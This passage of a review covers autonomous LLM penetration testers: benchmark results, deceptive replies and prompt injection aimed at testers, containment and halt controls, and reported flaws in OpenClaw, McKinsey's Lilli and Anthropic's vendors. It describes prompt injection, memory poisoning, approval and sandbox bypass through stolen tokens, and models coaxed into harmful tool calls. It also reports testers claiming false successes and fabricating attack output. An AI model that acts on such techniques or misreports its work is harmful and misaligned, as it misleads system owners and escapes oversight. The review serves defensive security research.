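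Erdem's runs are also a small test of the memory explanation. Qwen had its whole conversation history, and in 57 per cent of runs it tried a password from one service on another. Claude and Gemini had only about the last five exchanges and never did this. However, GPT-4o-mini had the same short history and reused credentials in 49 per cent of runs, so history length cannot fully explain the difference.

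Better organisation can make a tester more consistent without enabling it to solve harder problems. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested three designs on GPT-5, running each design three times on each of 30 challenges from XBOW, a public benchmark of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. Each application contains a flag, a secret string that a tester can retrieve only by carrying out a successful attack. The benchmark's makers have not released official solutions, which reduces the risk that a model learned the answers in training.

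| Design | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 19 | 12 | 45 |
| Agent and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 |
| Planner, agent and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 |

The single agent therefore solved 63 per cent of the challenges at least once, but succeeded in 50 per cent of its runs. An owner who orders only one test should expect something closer to the lower figure. Repeating the test would recover some of the difference, but would probably not help much with the challenges that none of the designs solved. Those mostly involved business logic, race conditions (flaws that depend on precise timing) and database injection where the application does not display the result.

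### Older results and newer models

The choice of model has affected results more than most design changes have. Bouchari and colleagues' single agent solved 9 challenges with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also solved 19 with Claude Opus 4.5, in one run per challenge.

In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on all 104 XBOW challenges without adding any security-specific tools or instructions. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 challenges in each of two passes, with 59 solved both times and 81 at least once. In results published in July, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 96 in each pass. The researchers planted a new random flag before each attempt, so a flag memorised in training would not have helped.

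GPT-5.5 has beaten the result of 19 out of 30. Even if all eight challenges it missed in one pass had been among Bouchari and colleagues' 30, it would have solved 22 of those. XBOW is now so easy that it can't distinguish the best testers from one another, although it can still reveal a poor design.

Specialised designs may add less than their developers hope. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source testing frameworks and two coding-agent baselines on selected XBOW challenges in April. The frameworks all used the same DeepSeek model. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs. The baselines, Kimi CLI and Claude Code with short instructions, scored 72 and 69, ahead of most of the frameworks.

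Some additions lowered the agents' scores. When Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge base from six frameworks, three improved, one from 42 to 57 and another from 83 to 90. The retrieved advice often did not fit the target and misled the agent. Dhakal and colleagues matched the models more closely and found that specialised designs can still help. However, repeated runs of the plain agent equalled or exceeded some of the published scores.

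*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of models, but it was published in June and is already dated. It covers 19 models tested on 300 servers, each with one vulnerable service and either one or three secure ones. The agent received the server's address and had to gain control of a command shell within limits such as 40 minutes or 40 steps. Success rates ranged from 10.7 per cent to 69.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro achieved the highest rate, on the servers with one secure service.

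Success correlated strongly with a model's score on LiveBench, a test of general ability (0.89 and 0.83 for the two types of server). None of the 19 models is newer than December 2025, and more capable models released since then would probably exceed 69.3 per cent. The extra secure services distracted the models only a little, lowering the average across all of them from about 39 to 36 per cent.

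These were also known vulnerabilities, and the agents had Metasploit, a standard collection of ready-made exploits. Gemini exploited a flaw disclosed after its training data ended because Metasploit already contained an exploit for it. The test therefore measures how well an agent recognises a vulnerable service and uses the right tool, and provides little evidence of how it would handle unknown flaws.

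Recent models have improved at the harder task of developing exploits. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level exercises. No model could solve any of them a year earlier. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

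PentestEval's rates of 3, 6 and 31 per cent are therefore poor estimates of what a tester can do at the end of 2026. But exploitation exercises do not show whether an agent can move through a network, so they do not supersede Jiang and colleagues' finding that many attacks stall after the first machine.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Codex succeeded on 96 of 104 challenges and Gemini 3 Pro on 69.3 per cent of servers, but the studies set different tasks and counted success differently, so these results do not show that Codex is the better tester.

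| Study | Task | Information at the start | How success was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhakal and colleagues | Retrieve a flag from one web application | Web address | Per pass, and over repeated passes |
| Luo and colleagues | Open a shell on one server | Server address | At least one success in three attempts |
| Erdem | Exploit three services on one server | Server address and phases of the attack | Per run, over 100 runs |
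| Lovelace and colleagues | Break into one practice machine | Name, operating system, address and objective | Per run, with subtasks scored on two machines |
| Jiang and colleagues | Break into three machines in sequence | Varied on purpose | At one, two and three machines |

The rule for repeated attempts alone can change a score enormously. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then:

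Chance of at least one success in three = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

Given its result of 69.3 per cent, Gemini's average success rate in a single attempt could be anywhere from about 33 to 69.3 per cent. It would be about 33 per cent if every server were equally hard, and 69.3 per cent if Gemini always succeeded on some servers and never on the rest.

The number of targets can also mislead. Luo and colleagues made their 300 servers by combining 30 vulnerabilities with different secure services, so an agent that can exploit one flaw is likely to succeed on most of the ten servers that contain it. Their confidence intervals treat the 150 servers of each type as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

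The information agents are given matters just as much. In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026), five open-source agents attacked 50 web vulnerabilities. They succeeded up to 90 per cent of the time when the researchers told them what the flaw was, but found only about half of the flaws on their own. In Jiang and colleagues' networks, the best score fell from 55.7 per cent with the most information to 15.4 per cent with the least. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes a generous baseline for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, in which each model starts with the network's layout and working credentials.

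There is no full list of the flaws in a live network, so no one can calculate what percentage of them a tester found. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven agent systems and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. That network is much closer to a client's system than XBOW is, but the results are harder to compare with a benchmark score. The most useful comparisons are within a study that keeps the targets, model and number of attempts the same.

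### When the evidence is false

Autonomous testers sometimes report successes that did not happen. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, eight of the 13 frameworks reported a false flag on at least one challenge, often because they mistook encoded text for the real flag. Changing the model to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem. A benchmark can check a reported flag against the correct one, but the owner of a real system has no correct answer to check against and needs independent validation.

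The target can also supply false evidence. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August by placing a proxy between the tester and Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable online shop. In half of the runs, the proxy changed selected replies after the shop had processed a request, so the flaw was still there but the tester saw misleading evidence. In the other half, the proxy passed every reply through unchanged.

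The experiment covered three flaws:

| Flaw | What the altered reply showed | How the tester could still find the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Database injection | A failed login or an empty search, every time | Test the flaw in a form that the proxy did not recognise |
| Access to another user's basket | The tester's own basket, apparently empty, on the first two attempts | Try a third time, or compare other baskets |
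| Password data inside a login token | A working token without the password data, once | Log in again |

Five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each completed 15 pairs of runs for every flaw, for a total of 450 runs. A run counted as a success only if the tester obtained the evidence, reported the flaw and supported the report with what it had seen. Software reconstructed the evidence, two AI judges assessed each report without knowing the model or condition, and a human expert checked every final judgement.

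When replies were altered, no model produced a supported report of the database injection. The testers still took a median of 14 more actions than in the matching normal runs and repeated themselves nine more times, so a long activity log would have been a poor sign of a thorough test.

Results differed for the login token. Testers obtained the password data in 45 of the 75 altered runs, and 44 of those runs led to a supported report. The main difficulty was obtaining real evidence, which testers nearly always used properly once they had it.

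The results differed between the flaws partly because of the experiment's design. The tester could get true evidence about the basket and the token by repeating an ordinary action, but in the injection test it had to suspect the replies and change its method. The experiment shows that testers can miss a real flaw when the evidence is consistently misleading, but not that injection is inherently harder for them to verify. A security filter that answers suspicious requests with a generic error might have a similar effect, even if nobody intended it to deceive a tester.

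### Attacks on the tester

False replies can mislead a tester about a flaw, but an indirect prompt injection in a page, file or error message may also control what the tester does next. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath warn in their September survey that a manipulated tester is worse than an ineffective one because it can take real action against the wrong target.

Some researchers argue that many existing guardrails suit chatbots better than autonomous testers. Those guardrails are designed for short, supervised conversations in which input comes through trusted channels and the output is only text. An autonomous tester works unsupervised through a long series of steps, takes input from the target and turns its own output into commands.

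The survey separates weaknesses in the model from those that the surrounding system adds. A model may have learned from poisoned training data, for example, and the tester built around it may add a memory, a knowledge base or other agents that an attacker can influence. Dividing the work among several agents creates more channels through which a false instruction can spread. A single agent avoids those channels, but no other component sits between its reasoning and its tools. The survey analyses published designs and does not measure how often such attacks succeed.

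An autonomous tester's memory can extend the effect of hostile content beyond one test. Markovic describes a study in which hostile web content planted instructions in a web agent's long-term memory, and the instructions carried over to later sessions and other sites. An operator who lets a tester reuse lessons from one client on the next therefore has to protect those lessons from tampering as well as disclosure.

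Defenders can exploit the same weakness. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research on planting deceptive material on a network to stop, delay or detect AI attackers. In an authorised test, such defences could make the tester miss real flaws, so the owner should decide beforehand whether to leave them on.

### Containing a test

A tester may misread its target or follow someone else's instructions, so containment must not depend on its judgement. Restricting its network access is the most direct protection. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with ARTEX, an open-source tester that people had used in real intrusions within weeks of its release. The researchers ran it on internal networks whose only outside connection was through a proxy to the model's provider. They disabled ARTEX's web-search and web-fetch tools and ran a four-part containment check before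 each set of experiments.

A test on a client's system cannot be quite so closed because the agent has to reach that system. The operator can still block all connections except those to the addresses in scope and the model's provider. Checking these limits before the test is important because a mistake in the network settings may go unnoticed until the agent connects to an outsider's system.

Found credentials need their own limits. A password in a client's file might belong to a contractor or open an account on a system that the client does not own. Before an agent tries a credential, the San Bernardino reviewers want a record of:

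- where it came from
- who owns it
- which target the agent may try it on
- when it expires
- which method of checking it the owner has authorised

Software outside the model could then block a login that does not match the record. This would also address one failure the review describes, because the agent would no longer have to remember which machine a password belongs to. If the owner is unknown, it is safest to report the credential without using it.

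The reviewers also want testers to restore every file, service, permission, scheduled task and policy that they change, and researchers to measure how well testers do this. The tester has to record the original state before making a change, and something other than the agent should check the result. Markovic reports that the reviewers warn against letting one model both carry out an action and decide whether it worked. Some harm cannot be undone, such as an hour in which customers were unable to log in.

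For that reason, the operator needs a way to halt a running test without the agent's cooperation. Luo and colleagues used a simple version in their experiments, forcibly ending the agent's process when a run reached its limit and then deleting the containers that held the agent and its target. On a live system, where nobody can delete the target, a halt control should also close the agent's open sessions, revoke its credentials and stop any jobs it has left running.

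The operator also needs to know when to stop a test. To evaluate testers, the reviewers recommend tracking the risk of locked accounts and disrupted services, and the alerts that a test sets off in the owner's security tools. A sudden rise in any of these during a test would also be a good reason to stop it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises customers to make sure before a test that the vendor's contract and insurance explicitly cover liability for the AI's autonomous actions.

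## What automated tests have found in agent gateways and applications

In 2026 several security companies ran their automated testers on real agent platforms and company systems. Nobody knew in advance what flaws these systems had, whereas a benchmark's flaws are put there by its makers. Most of the published accounts come from the companies that sell the testers. A fix by the affected vendor or a public vulnerability record can confirm that a flaw existed, but readers usually have only the seller's claims about how long a test took and how much human help it had.

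### A one-click takeover of OpenClaw

The security company Ethiack sells an autonomous tester called Hackian. On 26 January 2026, Ethiack launched Hackian against an OpenClaw gateway that its own staff had installed, giving it only the gateway's web address. Hackian started at 13:21 UTC and had a confirmed vulnerability at 15:05, according to *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026). RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on somebody else's machine.

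The flaw let the owner of a malicious web page take over a visitor's agent and run commands through it. It had two causes. OpenClaw's control panel, a web page for managing the gateway, accepted a connection setting from outside without checking it, which exposed the token that authorizes commands to the gateway. The gateway also didn't check which website had opened a connection to it. Browsers restrict ordinary web requests between sites, but they leave this check to the server for WebSockets, the two-way connections that OpenClaw used.

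The missing check mattered most for people who ran OpenClaw only on their own computer. Outsiders could not reach such a gateway directly, but the user's browser could, so keeping the gateway off the public internet did not protect it.

Although this was a black-box test, Hackian soon reconstructed the control panel's source code, because the panel served source maps, debugging files from which anyone can rebuild a web page's original code. Hackian noticed the unchecked setting in that code and built a proof of concept. A separate component, the Verifier, then confirmed that the flaw was exploitable. The result is good evidence that a tester can quickly find such a flaw in a web application that exposes its code, but weaker evidence about applications that hide it.

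Branquinho writes that Hackian worked fully autonomously. Ethiack's staff chose and installed the target, reported the flaw to OpenClaw's maintainers at 18:02 the same day, and submitted a fix on 27 January. The maintainers merged the fix the next evening, about 51 hours after the report. Branquinho credits the findings on local installations sometimes to Hackian and sometimes to "we", so the staff may have done some of that work too.

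### Who found CVE-2026-25253

A second company, depthfirst, found the same flaw by reading OpenClaw's source code. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes how depthfirst's AI system linked three pieces of code in separate files that were harmless alone but together exposed the token. A depthfirst researcher then discovered the missing origin check and combined the two weaknesses into a working attack.

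The same post explains that the consequences were so serious because the token carried administrator's rights, including the right to turn off approval prompts and to move commands out of the sandbox. OpenClaw's developers had built both controls to restrain the agent, but a person who held the token could bypass them. A reviewer could have examined the sandbox closely, found nothing wrong with it, and still missed this problem.

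CVE-2026-25253 covers the flaw that both companies describe. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, published its record on 1 February and cites posts from both. It is less clear who should be credited, because two Positive Technologies database entries list different people. *PT-2026-5584 · Openclaw · Openclaw* (2026) lists "0Xacb" and two others, presumably Ethiack's team, since three people signed Ethiack's post. *Openclaw · Openclaw · CVE-2026-25253* appears under the handle Mavlevin, presumably depthfirst's researcher.

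The two companies most likely found the flaw independently. depthfirst's researcher mentions that another person had reported the same bug. Ethiack's report dates from 26 January, but depthfirst gives no date for its own, so it is unclear which company found the flaw first.

The records also differ on the type of flaw. Branquinho describes cross-site request forgery. Positive Technologies calls it an authentication bypass that also allows server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. In NIST's record, MITRE assigns it to a broader class, the incorrect transfer of a resource between spheres. Counting OpenClaw's flaws by type is therefore difficult in the same way as sorting threats into STRIDE categories.

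OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's advisory in an open vulnerability database, rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while Positive Technologies rates it 10 under version 2. Positive Technologies also reports that attackers have exploited the flaw, and advises users to upgrade to version 2026.1.29 or later and replace any exposed credentials. The fix that depthfirst describes requires confirmation before the control panel connects to a new gateway.

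### Other flaws in OpenClaw's source code

Endor Labs sells a tool for static application security testing (SAST), which examines code without running it. The tool's AI-based engine traces data from where an attacker can supply it to where the program uses it dangerously. *AI SAST Finding* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the engine identified seven exploitable flaws in OpenClaw. Kennedy, who works at Endor Labs, checked each flaw by developing an exploit, whereas Hackian had left validation to software.

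Endor Labs described six of the flaws first. The severities below come from OpenClaw Hunt's *Six New Critical Vulnerabilities Patched* (2026).

| Part of OpenClaw | Kind of flaw | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway tool | SSRF | 7.6 |
| Image tool | SSRF | 7.6 |
| Telnyx webhook | Missing authentication | 7.5 |
| Urbit authentication | SSRF | 6.5 |
| Twilio webhook | Authentication bypass | 6.5 |
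| Browser upload | Path traversal | No score, rated high |

Telnyx and Twilio are telephone and messaging services that send notices of new events to an address called a webhook. If the receiver does not authenticate the sender, anyone can forge a notice. A reviewer who asked STRIDE's spoofing question about each outside service would have had a good chance of identifying both webhook flaws before anyone wrote the code. Path traversal means using a file name that leads outside the folder a program is supposed to stay in.

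Some coverage exaggerated the severity of the flaws. OpenClaw Hunt's title calls all six critical, as does Digital Watch's *OpenClaw vulnerabilities exposed by AI-powered code scanner*. But two of them scored 6.5 on the CVSS scale, where critical starts at 9.0, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* rates those two as moderate. OpenClaw's developers have released patches for all six.

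Unlike the others, the seventh flaw was one an attacker could reach only through the language model. OpenClaw has a tool that edits files by applying patches. When a sandbox was configured, the tool refused any file path outside it. Without a sandbox, which was the default for installations outside a container, the tool did not check the path, so it could overwrite or delete any file that OpenClaw's own permissions allowed. The attacker needed a valid access token and had to get the model to call the tool with the path of a target file.

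Kennedy tried ten ways of doing this, and nine failed:

| What the model did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Wrote text without calling the tool | 5 |
| Refused and explained why | 3 |
| Called the tool with a safe location instead | 1 |
| Called the tool with the harmful location | 1 |

In an installation with a sandbox, the successful method still got the model to make the harmful call, but the tool's own check blocked it. In one without a sandbox, the tool wrote the file. Kennedy concludes that the model was acting as a trust boundary that might fail on any given run. The comparison supports this well, since only the tool's check, a few lines of ordinary code, reliably stopped the attack.

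Exploiting the flaw requires a valid token, and anyone who holds one can already give the agent orders, so the practical risk is lower for a single user. The flaw matters more when an operator issues tokens to several people and relies on the workspace to limit what they can do. Its score of 8.8 is the same in both cases.

Endor Labs' engine found the flaw on 3 February. Kennedy validated it on 4 February and reported it on 5 February, and version 2026.2.14 fixed it on 14 February. The tool is now restricted to the workspace by default, with or without a sandbox.

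Other companies have run AI systems over the same code. Praetorian's system looks at the changes between versions of a program and ignores harmless ones, such as edits to documentation. It traces how data flows through each suspicious change and then tries to write a working exploit, so that researchers receive only confirmed findings. Reading only the changes avoids having to fit a large codebase into a context window, but it could miss a flaw that was there from the start, which is a drawback for a platform as young as OpenClaw.

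AISLE, which also sells AI security analysis, describes itself as the leading source of security disclosures for OpenClaw. Its findings include a critical access-control flaw that could let an attacker run arbitrary commands. However, a count of disclosures doesn't measure their importance, which varies widely across the several hundred advisories against OpenClaw.

The Chinese security company 360 makes the largest claim for full automation. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis*, from its 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, reports that the company's agent found more than 20 vulnerabilities in products from the OpenClaw ecosystem, including remote code execution, authentication bypass, privilege escalation and information disclosure. The company describes the process as automated from start to finish and calls the approach "Agent vs. Agent".

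Those labels mostly describe what an attacker would gain rather than the mistake in the code, so they don't show whether the attack had to involve a model. The total also covers a range of products, so adding it to Endor Labs' seven would not give a meaningful count of OpenClaw flaws.

### Tests of companies' live systems

CodeWall, a startup that sells an autonomous testing agent, used it to attack Lilli, an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. Lilli is in daily use and offers chat, document analysis and search across internal research. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent began on 28 February 2026 with only a domain name and had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. It had no credentials and, according to CodeWall, no human help.

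The attack gained access through SQL injection, in which text supplied by an outsider becomes part of a database command. Lilli's documentation listed more than 200 endpoints (addresses to which programs can send requests), 22 of which required no authentication. One of the 22 handled the values in a request safely but inserted the field names directly into a database query. CodeWall writes that ZAP, a widely used open-source scanner, did not detect this flaw, and that McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing in over two years.

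The testing agent worked out the injection from the database's error messages, which revealed a little more of the query at each attempt. A language model should be better at finding this kind of flaw than a scanner that sends standard inputs and looks for standard responses. The agent also combined the injection with a missing ownership check to read individual employees' search histories. It recorded 27 findings in all.

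CodeWall says the database held 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and the names of 728,000 files. It also held Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that tell the model how to behave. Anyone who could write to the database could have changed these instructions and so altered the advice that consultants received. CodeWall says an attacker could have done this, but does not report doing it itself. It also argues that such a change would leave no trace in the logs, but that depends on whether the database recorded changes.

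McKinsey's response is known mostly from second-hand accounts. CodeWall notified the firm on 1 March. According to CodeWall, McKinsey's head of security replied on 2 March, and the firm closed all the unauthenticated endpoints that day. A machine-written summary, OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), also states that McKinsey patched the flaw and that no client data was compromised. Because the conversations concerned client work, the claim about client data is consistent with CodeWall's account only if "compromised" excludes data that the tester could have read.

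Outside commentators have mostly accepted that the flaw existed but doubted the claimed scale. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) finds the vulnerability credible but the claimed scope not fully supported by evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* says that the access "allegedly" exposed messages, files and accounts. The quick repair supports CodeWall's claim that the flaw existed, but it does not establish how many messages the agent could have extracted.

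The choice of target is also unusual. CodeWall says its agent proposed McKinsey, citing the firm's public vulnerability disclosure policy and recent updates to Lilli. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) describes a vulnerability programme that invited such testing. This is still much looser than an ordinary penetration test, where the owner agrees the scope and timing beforehand. Ethiack avoided the question of permission by attacking its own installation.

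In October 2026 another startup, Cathedral, announced that its agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. The agents entered through sales, personnel and IT software from other vendors and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. The vendors' names and the specific vulnerabilities are not public.

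Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of its systems, but said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

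Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to outside products (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The 12-hour figure may therefore leave out much of the effort. Reports of failed attempts are rare, and this one came from the target.

Anthropic disabled the affected products until their vendors confirmed a fix, according to the Chinese news report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026). The report also quotes Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at Cognition, who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. Cathedral's target was the kind of business software that companies connect their agents to, rather than an agent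 platform.

*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported in November that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP, including ways around security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Developers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had disclosed privately still had no fix. Matthews credits the firm's researchers with the findings, so this is not a clear case of autonomous testing, although co-founder Noa Hen called AI's effectiveness at finding flaws a concern in itself.

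### Attacks on a seven-agent university system

Academic researchers have tested the model's side of an agent application more systematically. For *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (December 2025), Nguyen and Husain built a university information system from seven cooperating agents, using two frameworks for multi-agent software, AutoGen and CrewAI. They ran it on five models and tried 13 attack scenarios, including prompt injection, SQL injection, SSRF and tool misuse. They fixed the scenarios in advance, so the study measures how the target responds rather than how well an autonomous tester can explore.

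| Framework | Cases | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 65 | 34 | 52.3% |
| CrewAI | 65 | 20 | 30.8% |
| Both | 130 | 54 | 41.5% |

Five models, two frameworks and 13 scenarios make 130 combinations, so the total allows only one result for each. A second round could have changed many of these results, as in Erdem's repeated attacks. The gap of 14 cases between the frameworks is large enough to investigate. Results for a single model in a single framework are much less reliable, because with only 13 cases, one changed outcome moves the rate by nearly eight percentage points.

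The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already old when the study appeared, so the refusal rates should not serve as estimates for current systems. The comparison between frameworks may stay relevant longer, since it suggests that the software around a model affects whether the model refuses. Confirming this would require repeating the comparison with newer models and current versions of both frameworks.

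The overall refusal rate does not measure how many attacks succeeded, although Nguyen and Husain infer from it that more than half did. A model that does not refuse may write about the request without calling a tool, or call the tool with harmless arguments. The tool may reject the call, or the database account behind it may lack the necessary permission. Nguyen and Husain also describe models that made up the output of an attack they had not carried out.

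In Kennedy's ten attempts on OpenClaw, the model explicitly refused three times and only one attempt succeeded, so counting every attempt without a refusal as a success would give seven successes instead of one. In the university study, 76 cases had no refusal, which means the success rate was at most 58.5 per cent. To find the actual rate, a tester has to check the effect of each attempt, for example whether a protected record changed or the server sent the forbidden request.

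### Ordinary flaws and flaws that need a model

Most of the flaws that automated tests have documented on agent platforms are familiar from web application security. The table lists the model's role in each attack separately from the attack's possible effects on the model or its tools.

| Finding | Cause | Did the attack need the model? | What the agent platform added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25253 in OpenClaw | Unchecked connection setting and missing origin check | No | The token gave access to the user's accounts and command shell |
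| Endor Labs' first six flaws | Missing checks on addresses, callers and file names | No | More outside services and tools to secure |
| Endor Labs' seventh flaw | Missing check on file locations | Yes, to call the tool | The model's behaviour decided whether the attack worked |
| CodeWall's entry into Lilli | SQL injection without authentication | No | The database also held the model's instructions |
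| University scenarios | Varied by scenario | Yes | The model could pass an attack on to its tools |

Ordinary web flaws can do more damage in an agent platform than in a conventional application. A stolen login token for a shopping site might expose one account, while a stolen OpenClaw token could give an attacker access to messages, files and a command shell. SQL injection usually threatens a database, but in Lilli it would also have let an attacker change what the model told its users. Companies that deploy an agent platform should therefore start with conventional web testing, since fixes for such flaws are well understood and usually quick.

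Automated tests may miss flaws that involve the model, so these results don't show that such flaws are rare. Testers that look only for web flaws, such as MAPTA and AWE, would report much the same results whether or not a platform resisted prompt injection. Software can also confirm flaws in ordinary code more easily, whereas a validator that tries an attack through a model only once could discard a real flaw.

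The companies also chose which results to publish, which skews the evidence. Ethiack and CodeWall each describe one success in under two hours, but neither says how many other targets its agent attacked without result, so these cases don't give a success rate. Two hours is better read as the time a good run can take than as what a customer should expect.

The OpenClaw flaws have the strongest independent confirmation, because anyone can inspect the code and the fixes. That confirmation is much weaker evidence of how much the testing tools did without human help. The division of work is at least clear in Endor Labs' case, where the engine found the missing check on file locations by analysing the code, and Kennedy then had to establish by hand whether a model would ever make the harmful call.

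## What 470 published advisories for one agent platform show

Security companies' reports describe flaws that one tester found and its owner chose to publish. OpenClaw's advisories come from many researchers, so they show more broadly where an agent platform has flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues analysed all 470 advisories that researchers filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. For representative cases, they compared the code before and after the fix to identify the developers' mistake.

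The advisories came in three waves:

| Period | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |

The first wave was a coordinated audit. The second began while developers were still merging fixes from the first, and the third involved a wider group of researchers. The third wave was the largest because it lasted longest, but researchers filed more than twice as many advisories per day in late February. The filing rate depends on how hard people are looking as well as on how many flaws exist.

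### Where the flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues classified each advisory by attack surface, meaning an interface where an attacker can interact with the system. They defined ten surfaces and counted the advisories in February and again in April.

| Attack surface | What it covers | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connections to the central service and the rights of each caller | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
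| Channel input | Messages from chat services and checks on who sent them | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Rules on which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | The step from a tool call to an action, including file and browser tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | The sandbox around the agent's commands | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plug-ins and skills | Installation of third-party extensions | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
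| Context window | Everything the model reads during a session | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host | The operating system, files and network of the user's machine | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider | The connection to the service that runs the model | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Inter-agent communication | Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The April column has the counts to quote, but parts of the paper's later discussion still use the February counts, such as 35 for channel input.

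The gateway had the largest number of serious flaws, with 7 advisories rated critical and 47 rated high. Suwansathit and colleagues consider it the riskiest surface because it connects all the other components, so an attacker who controls it can reach them. The container boundary had only a third as many advisories as the gateway, with 2 rated critical and 14 rated high. Those two ratings made up 41 per cent of its advisories, compared with 45 per cent of the gateway's.

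The classification's second axis marks the attack stages at which each surface is useful. Five stages come from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue: initial access, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. Suwansathit and colleagues add context manipulation, in which an attacker changes what the model reads so that it makes the tool calls the attacker wants. Neither the gateway's access checks nor a command policy can prevent this stage.

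Inter-agent communication is the only surface marked at all six stages, although it had just one advisory. That part of the classification is a forecast that the advisories can't yet confirm.

### Three recurring causes

Of the 35 channel advisories in February, 13 came from the same mistake. Chat services usually give each account a permanent identifier and a name that its owner can change. OpenClaw's operator lists the people who may command the agent, and the affected adapters accepted a match on the changeable name. A stranger could gain control of the agent by adopting the name of someone on the list. On Telegram, somebody might also gain control by claiming a username that a trusted contact had given up.

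OpenClaw's own tests had confirmed that matching by username worked. After the fix, the same Telegram test passes only if OpenClaw blocks the message. Such tests can't reveal a flaw that the developers regard as a feature, whereas STRIDE's spoofing category directly prompts analysts to consider who else could pass for the user.

The fixes for Telegram and Nextcloud Talk removed name matching. The Telegram fix included a repair tool that replaces usernames in existing settings with permanent numbers, so that authorised people would not lose access. In May, OpenClaw's documentation still listed name matching as an option for Slack, Discord and several other services. An operator can therefore bring the weakness back, though the option's name begins with "dangerously" as a warning.

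Many of the command-policy flaws have a different cause. OpenClaw's filter reads the text of a proposed command to work out which program it would run and with which options, but the text is not enough to determine this. A shell can transform a command before running it, one program can contain many others, and some programs accept abbreviated options. Between 22 and 24 February, the developers fixed three flaws, each involving one of these behaviours, as separate bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute all three to the filter judging commands by their text rather than by what they would do.

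One proposed remedy is for the filter to interpret a command as the shell would. Alternatively, OpenClaw could start approved programs directly, without a shell. This is simpler and removes a source of ambiguity, although the filter would still need to know which programs can run others.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, in its current documentation, describes command approvals as guardrails for what the operator intends and acknowledges that they do not account for every way a program can load code. It recommends sandboxing or a separate machine for strong protection. It also says that, for a single trusted operator, commands run on the host without approval prompts by default.

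Many of the 77 command-policy advisories concern a control that an installation with that default does not use. In May, however, OpenClaw's security programme page described the opposite default, which denied commands unless they were on the list, so an operator should check the actual setting.

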